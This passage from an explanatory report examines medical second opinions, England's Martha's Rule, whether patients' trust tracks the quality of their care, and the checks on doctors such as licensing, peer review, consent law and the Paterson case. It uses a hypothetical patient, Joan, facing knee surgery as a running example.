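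Money and geography affect who can get a second opinion. In one study that Jahanzeb cites, having health insurance doubled the odds of seeking one. Some American studies found that Black patients sought second opinions less often than White patients, and others found no difference. People who live far from a specialist centre or need an interpreter also face obstacles. If second opinions do catch errors, errors in poorer patients' care are more likely to go uncorrected.

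Some countries have tried to fix this by law. Dutch patients have a legal right to a second opinion, and their basic insurance pays for it. In Germany, a directive that took effect in December 2018 entitles patients to a free second opinion before certain elective operations, and the doctor who recommends the operation must tell them about it at least ten days before the operation. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany*, 14.7% of 136 specialists said they didn't inform patients of this right, and 61.8% called the directive superfluous. The researchers had approached 3,305 specialists, and those who didn't respond may like the directive even less.

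### How often the second doctor disagrees

Second opinions often disagree with the first, but how often depends heavily on the patients and on what researchers count as disagreement. *Impact of Second Opinions in Breast Cancer Diagnostics and Treatment* (Heeg, Civil and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of women who came to a Dutch cancer hospital for a second opinion, about nine in ten of them on their own initiative. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* (Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues, 2020) studied a service in which a specialist reads a patient's scans and documents without meeting the patient. The table compares their results with some from the two reviews.

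| Patients | What researchers compared | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a national US programme, many specialties | First and second diagnosis | 56.8% confirmed, 17% clarified, 14.8% changed | Greenfield and colleagues |
| 588 US patients with cancer or blood disease | Diagnosis and treatment before and after | Diagnosis changed in 5.1%, treatment in 27.0% | Jahanzeb |
| 188 Dutch patients with lung cancer | Hospital records | Diagnosis differed in 9%, treatment advice in 37% | Jahanzeb |
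| 470 Dutch patients with untreated breast cancer | First hospital's plan and the treatment patients later had | Major discrepancy in 29.1%, minor in 16.2% | Heeg and colleagues |
| 1,281 German patients, mostly orthopaedic | First recommendation and a specialist's reading of the file | 64.8% not confirmed | Weyerstraß and colleagues |

In the cancer studies in Jahanzeb's review, between 5% and 69% of second opinions changed something, depending on the study. That range is too wide to give Joan a useful estimate for her own case. But the German service saw many people like her, since knees were its most common problem, and its specialists did not confirm 73.8% of the first recommendations about knees.

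In most of these studies, doctors disagreed more about treatment than about diagnosis. The diagnosis changed from malignant to benign for only two of the 470 Dutch women with breast cancer. The most common major discrepancy was over which treatment to give first. Of the 334 women whose first treatment Heeg and colleagues could compare, 59 had drug treatment first when the first hospital had planned surgery first, and 17 had surgery first when it had planned drug treatment first.

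Back problems seem to be different. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, a surgeon and a rehabilitation doctor together re-examined 485 people whom another surgeon had diagnosed. They agreed with the diagnosis in only 53% of cases, and in 17.9% they concluded that the problem wasn't in the spine.

In Greenfield and colleagues' lung cancer data, 53 of the 91 discrepancies had a potentially major effect on outcomes. Those 53 equal 28% of all 188 patients, which is the figure Jahanzeb gives. Greenfield and colleagues write that discrepancies had this effect in up to 58% of lung cancer cases, but 58% is the share of discrepancies rather than of patients.

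### Which doctor was right?

People decide for themselves whether to ask for a second opinion, and those with doubtful recommendations may be more likely to ask, so these findings don't show that two-thirds of the advice German patients receive about their joints is wrong. Suppose surgeons recommend knee operations to 1,000 people, and a second specialist would disagree in 200 cases. Many of those 200 are bothered by something about the advice, so 30% of them ask for a second opinion, compared with 5% of the other 800. A study of the 100 people who ask would find that the specialist disagreed in 60 cases. That rate of 60% is three times the 20% rate among all 1,000 people.

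A disagreement also doesn't show which doctor made a mistake, or whether either did. Heeg and colleagues counted a major discrepancy when the first hospital planned to remove a woman's breast but she later had only the lump removed. Brown pointed out that doctors often regard both operations as reasonable for early breast cancer. Some of these women may have learned of an option that suited them better, which is valuable but isn't the same as catching an error. And because the researchers compared the first hospital's plan with the treatment each woman eventually had, a woman who changed her mind would also count as a discrepancy.

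Comparing both opinions with an outside standard, such as treatment guidelines, is more informative because a departure from guidelines is better evidence of error than one colleague's disagreement. A guideline can still be wrong for a particular patient. Jahanzeb cites a German study of 164 patients with breast or gynaecological cancer in which 34.8% of first consultations did not comply with treatment guidelines.

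Lipitz-Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, had pairs of specialists review 120 cases from a large cancer centre in New York and judge whether the second opinion was likely to be better for the patient. The specialists expected it to help 42 patients, harm two and make no difference to the other 76. Most of the expected benefit came from less treatment. Among the 42, the second opinion removed or reduced surgery for 21 and added or extended it for six, and nine went from treatment to observation alone. The specialists expected a better prognosis for only 11 of the 42, and mostly fewer complications or side effects for the rest.

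One of the two harmed patients received no new advice. The patient delayed treatment while waiting for the second opinion, and the tumour bled badly enough to require a transfusion.

These are expected benefits, and the reviewers worked at the centre that had given the second opinions. Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues took precautions against favouritism, such as not letting reviewers assess their own patients, and the two reviewers in each pair agreed almost perfectly before discussing their answers. But reviewers at the same hospital are likely to share views about treatment, so they could agree because they have the same bias.

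Very few researchers have followed patients after a second opinion to see whether they got better. Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020), in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, followed 173 patients at a Dutch hospital, many with long-standing, unexplained tiredness or stomach pain. The second doctors made a new diagnosis in 13% of cases and started or changed a treatment in 56%. The main complaint improved or disappeared for 28% of patients. The figure was 52% among those with a new diagnosis and 25% among those without one, which suggests that finding the cause helped. But tiredness often passes by itself, and without a similar group who had no second opinion, we can't know how many would have recovered anyway.

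Of the patients who answered the German service's questions, about 60% had chosen the treatment that the second opinion recommended. They were no more satisfied with the result than those who had chosen something else. If the second doctor were usually right and the first usually wrong, we would expect them to be more satisfied. The second opinions may still have been useful, since patients who didn't follow them may have had good reasons.

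Greenfield and colleagues found that none of the 33 studies they reviewed had a control group or examined whether second opinions had unintended consequences. They also found no study of whether the benefits justify the cost. Half of Burger and colleagues' patients were still attending the hospital after 75 days, and 89% of the routine blood tests they had there repeated earlier ones. By the rule for when a check is worthwhile, these delays and repeated tests count against a second opinion even when the consultation is free.

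### When the second doctor copies the first

Like any check, a second opinion catches more errors if it is independent. Suppose Joan's question has a yes-or-no answer, and two surgeons each get such questions wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. If the second surgeon instead adopts the first surgeon's conclusion half the time and judges independently the other half, both are wrong in 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% of cases.

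| Out of 1,000 patients | Second surgeon always judges independently | Second surgeon copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| Only the first wrong | 90 | 45 |
| Only the second wrong | 90 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |

If the second surgeon copies the first surgeon's opinion half the time, the number of the first surgeon's errors that come to light falls from 90 to 45. Agreement also becomes less reassuring. Surgeons who agree are wrong in 10 of 820 cases (about 1%) when they judge independently, but in 55 of 910 (about 6%) with this much copying.

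In both columns, the first surgeon is wrong in half of the disagreements, so a patient who always followed the second surgeon would pay for another appointment and still get the wrong answer 10% of the time. If she instead asks a third, equally good and independent surgeon whenever the first two disagree, and follows the majority, her error rate falls to 2.8%. Following the second surgeon makes sense if that surgeon is known to be better. For example, an independent second surgeon who is wrong only 5% of the time would be right in 68% of disagreements with the first.

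There is some evidence that doctors influence each other in this way. Weyerstraß and colleagues describe an experiment in which orthopaedic surgeons were more likely to recommend an intervention if they knew the first doctor had recommended one. They also cite interviews with 65 oncologists, about two-thirds of whom thought that knowing the first recommendation was likely to influence the second.

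A doctor may also reach a different conclusion and keep quiet about it, which helps the patient no more than copying the first opinion would. Jahanzeb cites interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, who avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. Some disagreements are too small to worry a patient with, but the specialist decides which ones, and a difference that seems small to a specialist, such as an extra week in hospital, may matter a great deal to the patient.

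Doctors can share a bias even if they never speak to each other. In an American survey of 238 men with prostate cancer and their urologists, the share of urologists recommending surgery rose from 71% at the first opinion to 91% at the second, and some of those recommendations were for low-risk cancers. If the second urologists had only copied the first, the rate would have stayed at about 71%. Men who already wanted an operation may have sought out a surgeon, and the second urologists may also have favoured the treatment they were trained to give. Either way, a second recommendation for surgery was weaker confirmation of the first than the patient might have thought.

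This is a particular problem because people often take a second opinion to mean one from the same specialty, which is also how Jahanzeb defines it. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review of 12 studies, found that services patients approached themselves usually offered another surgeon, while insurers' services used doctors who didn't operate. Agreement about whether the patient needed surgery ranged from 0% to 83%. A doctor who doesn't operate is less likely to share a surgeon's enthusiasm for operating. But insurers save money when patients avoid surgery, so Joan should ask who is paying for that opinion too.

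The second hospital may gain from disagreeing. Of the 470 Dutch women with untreated breast cancer, 62% stayed at the second hospital for all their treatment. They may well have had good reasons, since it specialises in cancer. The German rules for free second opinions address this conflict of interest by barring the specialist from profiting from the patient.

Joan already has the view of the rheumatologist, who has no operating list to fill. If she also sees another surgeon, she could bring the scan but hold back the first surgeon's letter until the second has given his opinion. She should then show him the letter and ask him to explain any difference, because the first surgeon may have noticed something he missed. She shouldn't withhold test results or her medical history, because any independence this added would come mainly from making his opinion worse.

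New tests can also keep the second doctor from relying on the same faulty results as the first. Among the Dutch women with breast cancer, the two hospitals differed in 51.3% of cases where the second took new images and 37.2% of cases where it did not. This gap may also exist because doctors ordered new images mainly when they already had doubts.

### Does asking damage trust in the first doctor?

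Many patients don't want a second opinion even when one is free. May, Bruch and colleagues (2022), in *Second opinion opportunity declined*, interviewed 62 Germans after a planned operation on their womb, tonsils or shoulder, 54 of whom had not sought a second opinion. Many trusted the doctor who recommended the operation, often after years of treatment, and said it had never occurred to them to ask anyone else. Others had been in pain for a long time and just wanted the operation, or expected to wait months for another appointment. One woman said asking would have been a little embarrassing because her doctor might take it as distrust.

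May and colleagues describe a small group of patients who felt rushed and poorly informed but trusted the doctor and agreed to surgery at once. None sought a second opinion, and one called her operation the biggest mistake she had ever made. The study included only people who had surgery, so it leaves out those who got a second opinion and cancelled. It can't show how many patients who felt rushed and poorly informed would have been better off asking for one.

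The fear of damaging the relationship may be exaggerated. Greenfield and colleagues report that some patients trusted their first doctor more after a second opinion. In the US programme, 87% of patients felt more confident about their diagnosis or treatment afterwards. One would hope for this if the second doctor confirms the advice. Joan could tell her surgeon that she expects to come back to him but would like to be surer first.

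A second opinion can increase a patient's trust in the first doctor for a bad reason. If specialists hide small disagreements to protect their colleagues, some patients will leave with more confidence in the first doctor than the specialist has. Patient satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether the second opinion helped. In one survey that Greenfield and colleagues cite, 51% of patients thought the second doctor communicated better, and 41% found the second doctor friendlier. Patients may value such a consultation highly whether or not it improves their treatment. Among patients at a neurology clinic, satisfaction fell back to its starting level within two years.

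A second opinion that confirms the first doesn't always comfort patients. Jahanzeb describes 70 Dutch patients, many of whom hoped to hear something different about advanced cancer. Most found that the second opinion largely or completely agreed with the first. They were less uncertain afterwards but no less anxious.

### Martha's Rule

A second opinion takes days or weeks to arrange, which is too slow for a patient whose condition is worsening by the hour. In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. She developed sepsis in hospital, and her parents repeatedly told staff that she was deteriorating. She died that August. A coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

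Her parents, Merope Mills and Paul Laity, campaigned for families to have a way to call in other doctors. The National Health Service in England began introducing one, called Martha's Rule, in 2024. NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026) explains how it works. Staff must ask patients or their families at least once a day how the patient is doing. If the patient is getting worse and the team isn't responding, the patient or family can phone for an urgent review. Staff who think their colleagues are missing something can also ask a different team to review the patient.

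Suppose Joan has the operation and becomes feverish and confused that night. Her sister tells a nurse, who says this is normal after an anaesthetic. The sister can then phone the number on the ward poster without knowing what is wrong. She only has to notice that Joan isn't herself, which she can probably judge better than a nurse who met Joan that morning.

The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper says in *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026) that the reviewer should be a suitably skilled clinician independent of the patient's care team, and that someone should explain the outcome to the person who called. The rule doesn't give anyone a right to a particular test or treatment. It also isn't a general second-opinion service, so Joan couldn't use it to settle whether she needs her cartilage trimmed.

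The most recent published counts, from Penningtons Manches Cooper, cover September 2024 to July 2026. Hospitals recorded 19,177 calls in that period, of which 5,660 concerned acute deterioration, meaning that the patient was rapidly getting worse. After 749 of the calls, staff transferred the patient to intensive care or another form of more specialised care. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown of the 13,481 calls made up to that month. Of these, 4,336 concerned acute deterioration. They led to 574 transfers and 1,930 other changes in treatment, so about 19% of all calls changed the patient's treatment.

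The share of calls about acute deterioration has fallen as more hospitals have joined, from 41% in the counts up to July 2025 (NHS England, *Martha's Rule Programme July 2025*, 2025) to 30% a year later. Families may be calling with less serious worries now that more of them know about the rule. Many of the other calls concern poor communication or badly coordinated care, and sorting these out can help a patient too. A hospital can sensibly accept several unnecessary reviews for each one that finds a patient in danger when the alternative is missing a case like Martha's.

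Trained callers are right about deterioration more often than untrained ones. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that 61% of the 1,781 calls from staff helped to identify deterioration. Subtracting the staff figures from the totals gives about 28% for patients and families. But patients and families made many more calls, so they accounted for 2,967 of the 4,047 cases identified by then, nearly three times as many as staff.

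NHS England calls the transfers "potentially life-saving". Some of them probably were, but the counts don't show how many patients the original team would have transferred anyway an hour or two later. To find that out, researchers would need to compare deaths and emergency transfers at similar hospitals with and without the rule, which is becoming difficult because 221 sites already have it. The National Institute for Health and Care Research plans to fund a national evaluation of the rule's outcomes and staffing.

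Patients also have to know that the rule exists. In a survey of 2,047 people in September 2025, 32% had heard of it, and people with higher education were four times as likely as others to know about it. Yet 26.1% of the calls about acute deterioration concerned patients from the most deprived groups, compared with 14.5% for the least deprived. This pattern is more encouraging than the one for ordinary second opinions, though poorer people may simply be more likely to become seriously ill in hospital. An early evaluation at three hospitals found barriers for people who are isolated, have a cognitive impairment or don't speak English well. A patient who is too confused to phone and has no visitors still depends on staff to notice that they are getting worse.

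The government extended the rule from ordinary wards to maternity and newborn care in June 2026, and NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) set a deadline of March 2028 for every emergency department. A pilot in seven hospital trusts had led to only 69 calls, some of which resulted in urgent surgery or intensive care, and the trusts had managed without hiring extra clinical staff.

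## Does patients' trust follow the quality of care, and who checks when it does not?

Joan likes her surgeon, who listens to her and drew her a diagram of the tear. If patients generally trusted skilled doctors more than unskilled ones, her good opinion of him would be evidence that he operates well, and she might decide she didn't need another appointment. Researchers have looked for this link by comparing patients' trust and ratings with medical records, test results and death rates.

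### How researchers measure trust

*Measuring trust in one's physician*, a review of 225 articles, found that 44 used some version of a questionnaire called the Wake Forest Physician Trust Scale. In another 49, the researchers had written their own questions and done little to test them.

The full scale has ten statements about the patient's own doctor, which patients rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). *Relationship between trust and patient involvement in medical decision-making* used a version with Dutch patients that includes the statement that the doctor "is extremely careful and accurate" and another that the doctor sometimes puts his or her own interests above the patient's medical interest. Researchers reverse the score for the second statement, so that complete disagreement counts as 5, and then average the ten scores.

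A shorter version has five statements and gives total scores from 5 to 25. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* used it to measure people's trust in their own doctors, and used a similar set of statements, such as "A doctor would never mislead me about anything", to measure trust in the whole profession.

Two patients can give a surgeon the same total score for trust for different reasons. Suppose Joan gives the surgeon five points for honesty and two for skill, while her neighbour gives him two for honesty and five for skill. Joan has reason to ask whether someone else should operate, while her neighbour has reason to ask whether the operation is needed at all. The sociologist Jonathan Imber (2017), in *How Navigating Uncertainty Motivates Trust in Medicine*, adds that patients have to trust the science behind a doctor's skills. Joan could give the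 surgeon full marks for honesty and skill and still doubt that research supports trimming cartilage.

The scale gives its highest scores to patients who have stopped asking questions. The clinic version in *The association of patient trust and self-care among patients with diabetes mellitus* includes having "no worries about putting your life in the hands of the doctors". Joan is checking because she has a few worries, so she would score lower even though her attitude is sensible. The scale also can't show whether a doctor deserves the trust, since a dangerous surgeon and an excellent one can both get 25 out of 25 from their patients.

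The scale also doesn't work equally well with everyone. Cronbach's alpha shows how consistently people answer a set of related statements, with a maximum of 1. It was 0.93 in the original validation study but only 0.52 among the college students in *Examining associations between medical fear and perceptions of provider trust*, so the students' total scores may not measure a single attitude.

### Do patients who trust their doctors get better results?

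*Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017) combined 47 studies with 34,817 participants. It expressed each link between trust and a health outcome as a correlation, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

| Outcome | Number of studies | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with care | 15 | 0.57 |
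| Quality of life | 5 | 0.18 |
| Patients' own reports of healthy behaviour, such as taking medicines | 21 | 0.14 |
| Symptoms | 13 | 0.13 |
| Objective measures, such as blood pressure | 15 | −0.02 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. Trust therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in satisfaction, 2% in healthy behaviour and almost none in objective results.

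The strong link with satisfaction is to be expected, because "I trust my doctor completely" and "I am satisfied with my doctor" are nearly the same statement. The direction of cause is also unclear, because patients may trust their doctors more when they feel better, and only four of the 47 studies clearly measured trust before the outcome. Birkhäuer and colleagues also found weaker links in the better studies, although the statistical evidence for this was borderline.

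Trust could still affect individual patients' health despite the correlation of −0.02. It makes patients more likely to follow advice, which helps them if the advice is good and harms them if it is bad. In a group of patients with good and bad doctors, these effects could partly cancel out. Objective results also depend heavily on how ill people were to begin with, so a real benefit might be hard to see. Still, Joan can't treat her trust in the surgeon as a sign that her knee will heal.

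### Do better doctors get better ratings?

In *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, Chang, Hays and colleagues (2006) tested this more directly by comparing the ratings of 236 frail Americans aged 65 or over with the care they received. They used medical records and interviews to check whether doctors had done what good care required for 22 conditions. Patients gave higher ratings to care from doctors who communicated well, but their ratings were not significantly related to the technical quality of the care. Chang said in a summary from RAND (2006), the research institute that led the study, that anyone who wants to know about technical quality has to look at medical records.

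Online reviews are no better a guide to the quality of heart surgeons. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* (Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues, 2016) compared the online ratings of 614 surgeons with their patients' death rates after bypass operations, which five American states publish. The average rating was 4.4 out of 5 both for the quarter of surgeons with the lowest death rates and for the quarter with the highest. Half the ratings came from four reviews or fewer, so chance could have hidden a weak link, though one that weak would be of little use to a patient choosing a surgeon.

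Doctors' opinions of each other don't match patients' ratings very closely either. McGrath, Priestley and colleagues (2018), in *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians*, analysed reviews of 41,104 American doctors, including 1,142 whose peers had chosen them as "Top Doctors". Overall, patients rated these doctors no differently from other doctors, except in four specialties, including family medicine. But peers may choose a doctor for being famous.

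Staff may be better judges than patients. *Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities*, a study of clinics in Ghana, found that technical quality correlated at about −0.10 with patients' opinions and 0.46 with staff opinions. Unlike Joan, who sees only her own treatment, nurses see how a doctor treats hundreds of patients.

Patients can still report useful things. *Patient-reported experience and quality of care for people with schizophrenia* found that patients' satisfaction was not significantly correlated with an audit's overall score for care, but their ratings of their own mental health outcome were (a correlation of 0.33). Wider research on patients' experience has usually found that better experience goes with safer and more effective treatment, perhaps partly because a patient who feels able to speak up can prevent an error. So the surgeon's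 habit of listening is an advantage to Joan, though it isn't evidence of his surgical skill.

### Has trust in doctors fallen?

*Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of 443,455 American adults. The share with "a lot" of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, but some of that fall may reflect a change in the question in 2022. Before then it asked whether doctors and hospitals would do the right thing to handle the coronavirus outbreak, and afterwards whether they would "do what is right". The sample also came from paid online panels rather than a random selection of the public.

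Most people who stopped saying they trusted doctors "a lot" still trusted them "some". Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Comparison of Confidence in Custodians of Public Health* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the share answering "a lot" fell by 22 points before 2023, while the share answering either "a lot" or "some" fell by only 6. Trust was fairly flat from 2023 onwards.

People also seem to trust their own doctor more than doctors in general. In August 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 87% of Americans were confident that their own doctor, nurse or other main provider gave trustworthy information, compared with 88% two years earlier. Confidence in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, fell from 72% to 61% over the same period.

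Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings* reports that 57% of people gave doctors as a profession a high rating for ethics in December 2025. Earlier Gallup polls found 65% in 2019, 77% in 2020 and 53% in 2024, so a comparison that starts in 2020 measures the fall from an unusual peak.

Lower trust can still change what people do. In the 2023 surveys, Perlis and colleagues found that people with a lot of trust had about five times the odds of having had a COVID-19 vaccine as people with none, after adjusting for factors such as age and education. In *The State of Trust*, by the AAMC Center for Health Justice, 17% of American adults said a lack of trust had led them to delay or avoid seeing a doctor, and some of them will have missed treatment they needed.

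### Why average trust says nothing about calibration

Calibrated trust is higher for more reliable doctors. A survey average can't show whether patients' trust is calibrated, because it combines patients who have good doctors with patients who have bad ones. Suppose half of all patients have a doctor who is right 90% of the time, and the other half have one who is right 60% of the time.

| | Confidence in the better doctor | Confidence in the worse doctor | Average confidence |
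|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| If patients learn who is reliable | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| If patients are misled about who is reliable | 60% | 90% | 75% |

Average confidence falls by five points in both the second and third rows. In the second row, patients' confidence exactly matches the doctors' reliability. In the third, it is 30 points too low for one doctor and 30 points too high for the other. A reader who saw only the average could not tell the improvement in the second row from the much worse result in the third.

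The reasons people give for low trust don't show whether trust has become better or worse calibrated either. Perlis and colleagues looked at answers from 200 people with low trust, and 35% mentioned money coming before patients, while 27.5% mentioned poor care or negligence. A person whose surgeon was negligent has good reason to trust that surgeon less. To detect a change in calibration, researchers would need to measure each patient's trust and the quality of that patient's doctor at the same time, then repeat both measurements years later.

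### Who checks on the patient's behalf?

Since patients are poor judges of technical quality, other people do much of the checking for them. Few of these checks have an equivalent yet for AI assistants.

| Check | What it tests | Who sees the result | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and recertification | Whether a doctor meets a minimum standard | The public sees the licence, but not most of the evidence behind it | The evidence leaves out poor work |
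| Peer review of deaths and complications | Whether poor care contributed to a bad result | Colleagues and hospital managers | Colleagues are lenient, or the harm appears years later |
| Double reading of scans | Whether a second reader sees the same thing | The readers, while the patient gets only the final result | The second reader copies the first, or both overlook the same thing |
| Pharmacist and nurse checks | Whether a drug and its dose are safe for the patient | The doctor who prescribed it | The checker assumes the doctor must be right |
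| Liability | Whether negligence caused harm | Lawyers, insurers and sometimes a court | Most injured patients never sue |
| Consent law | Whether the doctor disclosed important risks and alternatives | The patient, before treatment | The doctor gives a false account, or the patient doesn't understand a true one |

A licence is the easiest of these for Joan to look up. Since 2012, British doctors have had to renew theirs every five years through revalidation, which relies on yearly appraisals that include feedback from colleagues and patients. In the United States, state boards issue licences and separate specialty boards recertify doctors. These systems remove some impostors and some dangerous doctors, but many licensed doctors still misread simple statistics. Patient feedback is also a weak test of skill if patients mostly notice how well a doctor communicates.

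Peer review examines the surgeon's work more closely. At a morbidity and mortality meeting, doctors discuss patients who died or had complications and ask what they could have done differently. They can judge details that Joan couldn't follow. But they also have to keep working together, and they may share the surgeon's preference for operating. Most US states keep peer review records out of lawsuits so that doctors will speak frankly, but this means patients can't find out which surgeons' cases come up repeatedly.

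The published death rates that Okike and colleagues used let the public see results too. The states adjust for how ill each surgeon's patients were:

adjusted death rate = (actual death rate ÷ expected death rate) × state average

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 very ill patients and four die, which is the number the state would expect. His adjusted death rate equals the state average. The adjustment removes some of the penalty for taking difficult cases, but only as far as the state can measure difficulty.

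Chance is harder to remove. The average adjusted death rate among the 614 surgeons was 1.68%. If a surgeon with that risk does 100 operations in a year, there is about an 18% chance that nobody dies and a 9% chance that four or more patients do. Two equally good surgeons could therefore have very different records. For Joan's operation, death rates would be almost useless, because very few people die from having a cartilage trimmed.

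Double reading catches errors before they do harm. In British breast screening, two trained readers examine each woman's X-rays, and a third reader or a panel usually settles any disagreement. This takes twice as much expert time, and hospitals don't routinely do it for ordinary scans such as Joan's. Double reading is most useful when the second reader doesn't know what the first one decided, just as a second surgeon should give an opinion before reading the first surgeon's letter. Even readers who work separately may both miss something else because they are looking for cancer.

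Drug checks matter because no doctor remembers every interaction between drugs. Imber describes the case of Libby Zion, a young American woman whose death led to limits on junior doctors' hours. She died because the junior doctors treating her didn't know that the painkiller they gave her interacted with her antidepressant. A pharmacist who compares a new prescription with everything else a patient takes can catch this kind of mistake, provided the list of medicines is complete. Nurses also confirm the patient's name, the drug and the dose at the bedside.

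Liability usually applies only after a patient has been harmed. To win a negligence case, Joan would have to show that the surgeon's care fell below an accepted standard and that this caused her injury. Localio and colleagues' *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (1991) compared hospital records with legal claims in New York and estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. A surgeon who has never been sued may therefore have injured many people. American insurers must report malpractice payments to a national database, which hospitals and licensing boards can search but patients can't.

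### What a surgeon has to tell Joan

Unlike the other checks, consent law gives patients information they can use to check their doctor's advice. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes who gave birth in 1999. Diabetic mothers have a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. Montgomery's obstetrician didn't mention this risk, partly because she thought that women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean. Her son's shoulders did get stuck, and the loss of oxygen left him with severe disabilities.

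British courts had previously asked mainly whether a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet about the risk. The Supreme Court said a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk and any reasonable alternative treatment. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. If Joan looks after a grandchild she has to carry upstairs, a risk of lasting stiffness may be material for her even if most patients would ignore it.

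Joan's surgeon should therefore tell her about exercises if they are a reasonable alternative. But in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors decide which alternatives are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports them. A surgeon who believes, with that support, that exercises won't work may not have to mention them, so Joan may have to ask.

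A signed consent form is also weak evidence that the patient understood it. The judges in *Montgomery* said that doctors can't meet their duty by bombarding patients with technical information. And consent law depends on the doctor telling the truth, which a worried patient may want to check.

### When nurses followed a dangerous order

In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested whether nurses would stop an unsafe order. A man phoned 22 American hospital wards, said he was a doctor, and told a nurse who didn't know him to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The hospital didn't allow orders by phone, the drug wasn't on the approved list, and the label on the box gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Astroten was really a harmless sugar capsule.

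Twenty-one of the 22 nurses were about to give the drug when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to other nurses, ten of 12 qualified nurses and all 21 student nurses said they would refuse. People are evidently poor at predicting how they will respond to an authority, which is a reason to doubt that the 93% of patients in the heart disease survey who said they would ask their doctor questions would all do so.

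In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977), Rank and Jacobson repeated the test with some changes. The drug was Valium, which nurses knew well, the caller used the name of a doctor at their hospital, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. Because Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, we can't tell which change mattered most. But these nurses had enough knowledge to recognise the error and someone to ask about it, both of which a checker needs.

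The first experiment shows how a formal check can add no protection. The hospital had a rule, a label and a trained nurse to stop a caller's mistaken order from reaching the patient. When the nurse trusted the caller over the label, her check was no longer independent, and she repeated his error. Hospitals can make refusal easier by telling nurses in advance that they may stop any order they think is unsafe, and by supporting nurses who stop an order that turns out to be safe.

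### Ian Paterson

Ian Paterson was a breast surgeon in NHS and private hospitals in the English Midlands. He told some patients who had no cancer that they had it or might soon develop it, and then operated on them. On others who did have cancer, he performed what he called a cleavage-sparing mastectomy. This left behind breast tissue that a mastectomy is meant to remove, which raised the risk that the cancer would return. In 2017 a court convicted him of wounding ten patients, and he is serving a 20-year sentence.

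Many of his patients described him as charming and reassuring, and they would probably have said they trusted him highly. In 2020, an independent inquiry led by Bishop Graham James reported that the health system had failed to protect them at almost every level.

Colleagues raised concerns about Paterson in 2003, but the NHS hospital let him go on operating. Managers told him to stop performing cleavage-sparing mastectomies in 2007, but they didn't suspend him until 2011. He held a licence throughout. Specialists were supposed to discuss cancer patients at joint meetings, but these didn't effectively check his work. Reviewing deaths soon after surgery would not have helped much, because a cancer that grows from tissue left behind may take years to appear.

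Patients also couldn't give meaningful consent, because they didn't know that an operation departed from normal practice or that they didn't need one. The private hospitals let the surgeon use their buildings but didn't employ him, and many patients hadn't realised how little responsibility the hospitals accepted for his work. When injured patients sought compensation, his professional indemnity organisation could withhold cover because his conduct was criminal.

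Some of the checks open to Joan might have helped Paterson's patients. A second surgeon who looked at the original test results could have told a healthy woman that she didn't have cancer. But a patient who trusted Paterson had little reason to ask for a second opinion, and his colleagues had more evidence against him than any patient did. The inquiry recommended creating a single public source of information about each consultant's work and giving patients time to think before they consent. It also recommended sending patients a letter that explains their condition and treatment in plain language, with a copy to their GP.

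### Can accountability damage trust?

After a scandal like Paterson's, people usually ask for more monitoring. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that monitoring can make matters worse. She thinks we should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. To place trust well, Joan needs evidence about the surgeon's honesty and competence that she can assess for herself.

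O'Neill complains that targets, audits and league tables often don't supply this evidence. They measure what is easy to count, and professionals then work to improve those numbers. They also mainly inform managers and regulators, while the public sees figures it can't interpret and learns that someone distrusts its doctors. Joan might read that her hospital met 94% of its targets and learn nothing about who should operate on her knee. Guerrero's proposed database of experts could have the same problems.

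O'Neill favours checking professionals through what she calls intelligent accountability, in which independent people with enough time and expertise examine the work itself and report on it in terms that others can question. She also doubts that people have lost as much trust as polls suggest, because those who tell a pollster that they distrust doctors often go on seeing them. The finding that 87% of Americans are confident in their own provider is consistent with her view.

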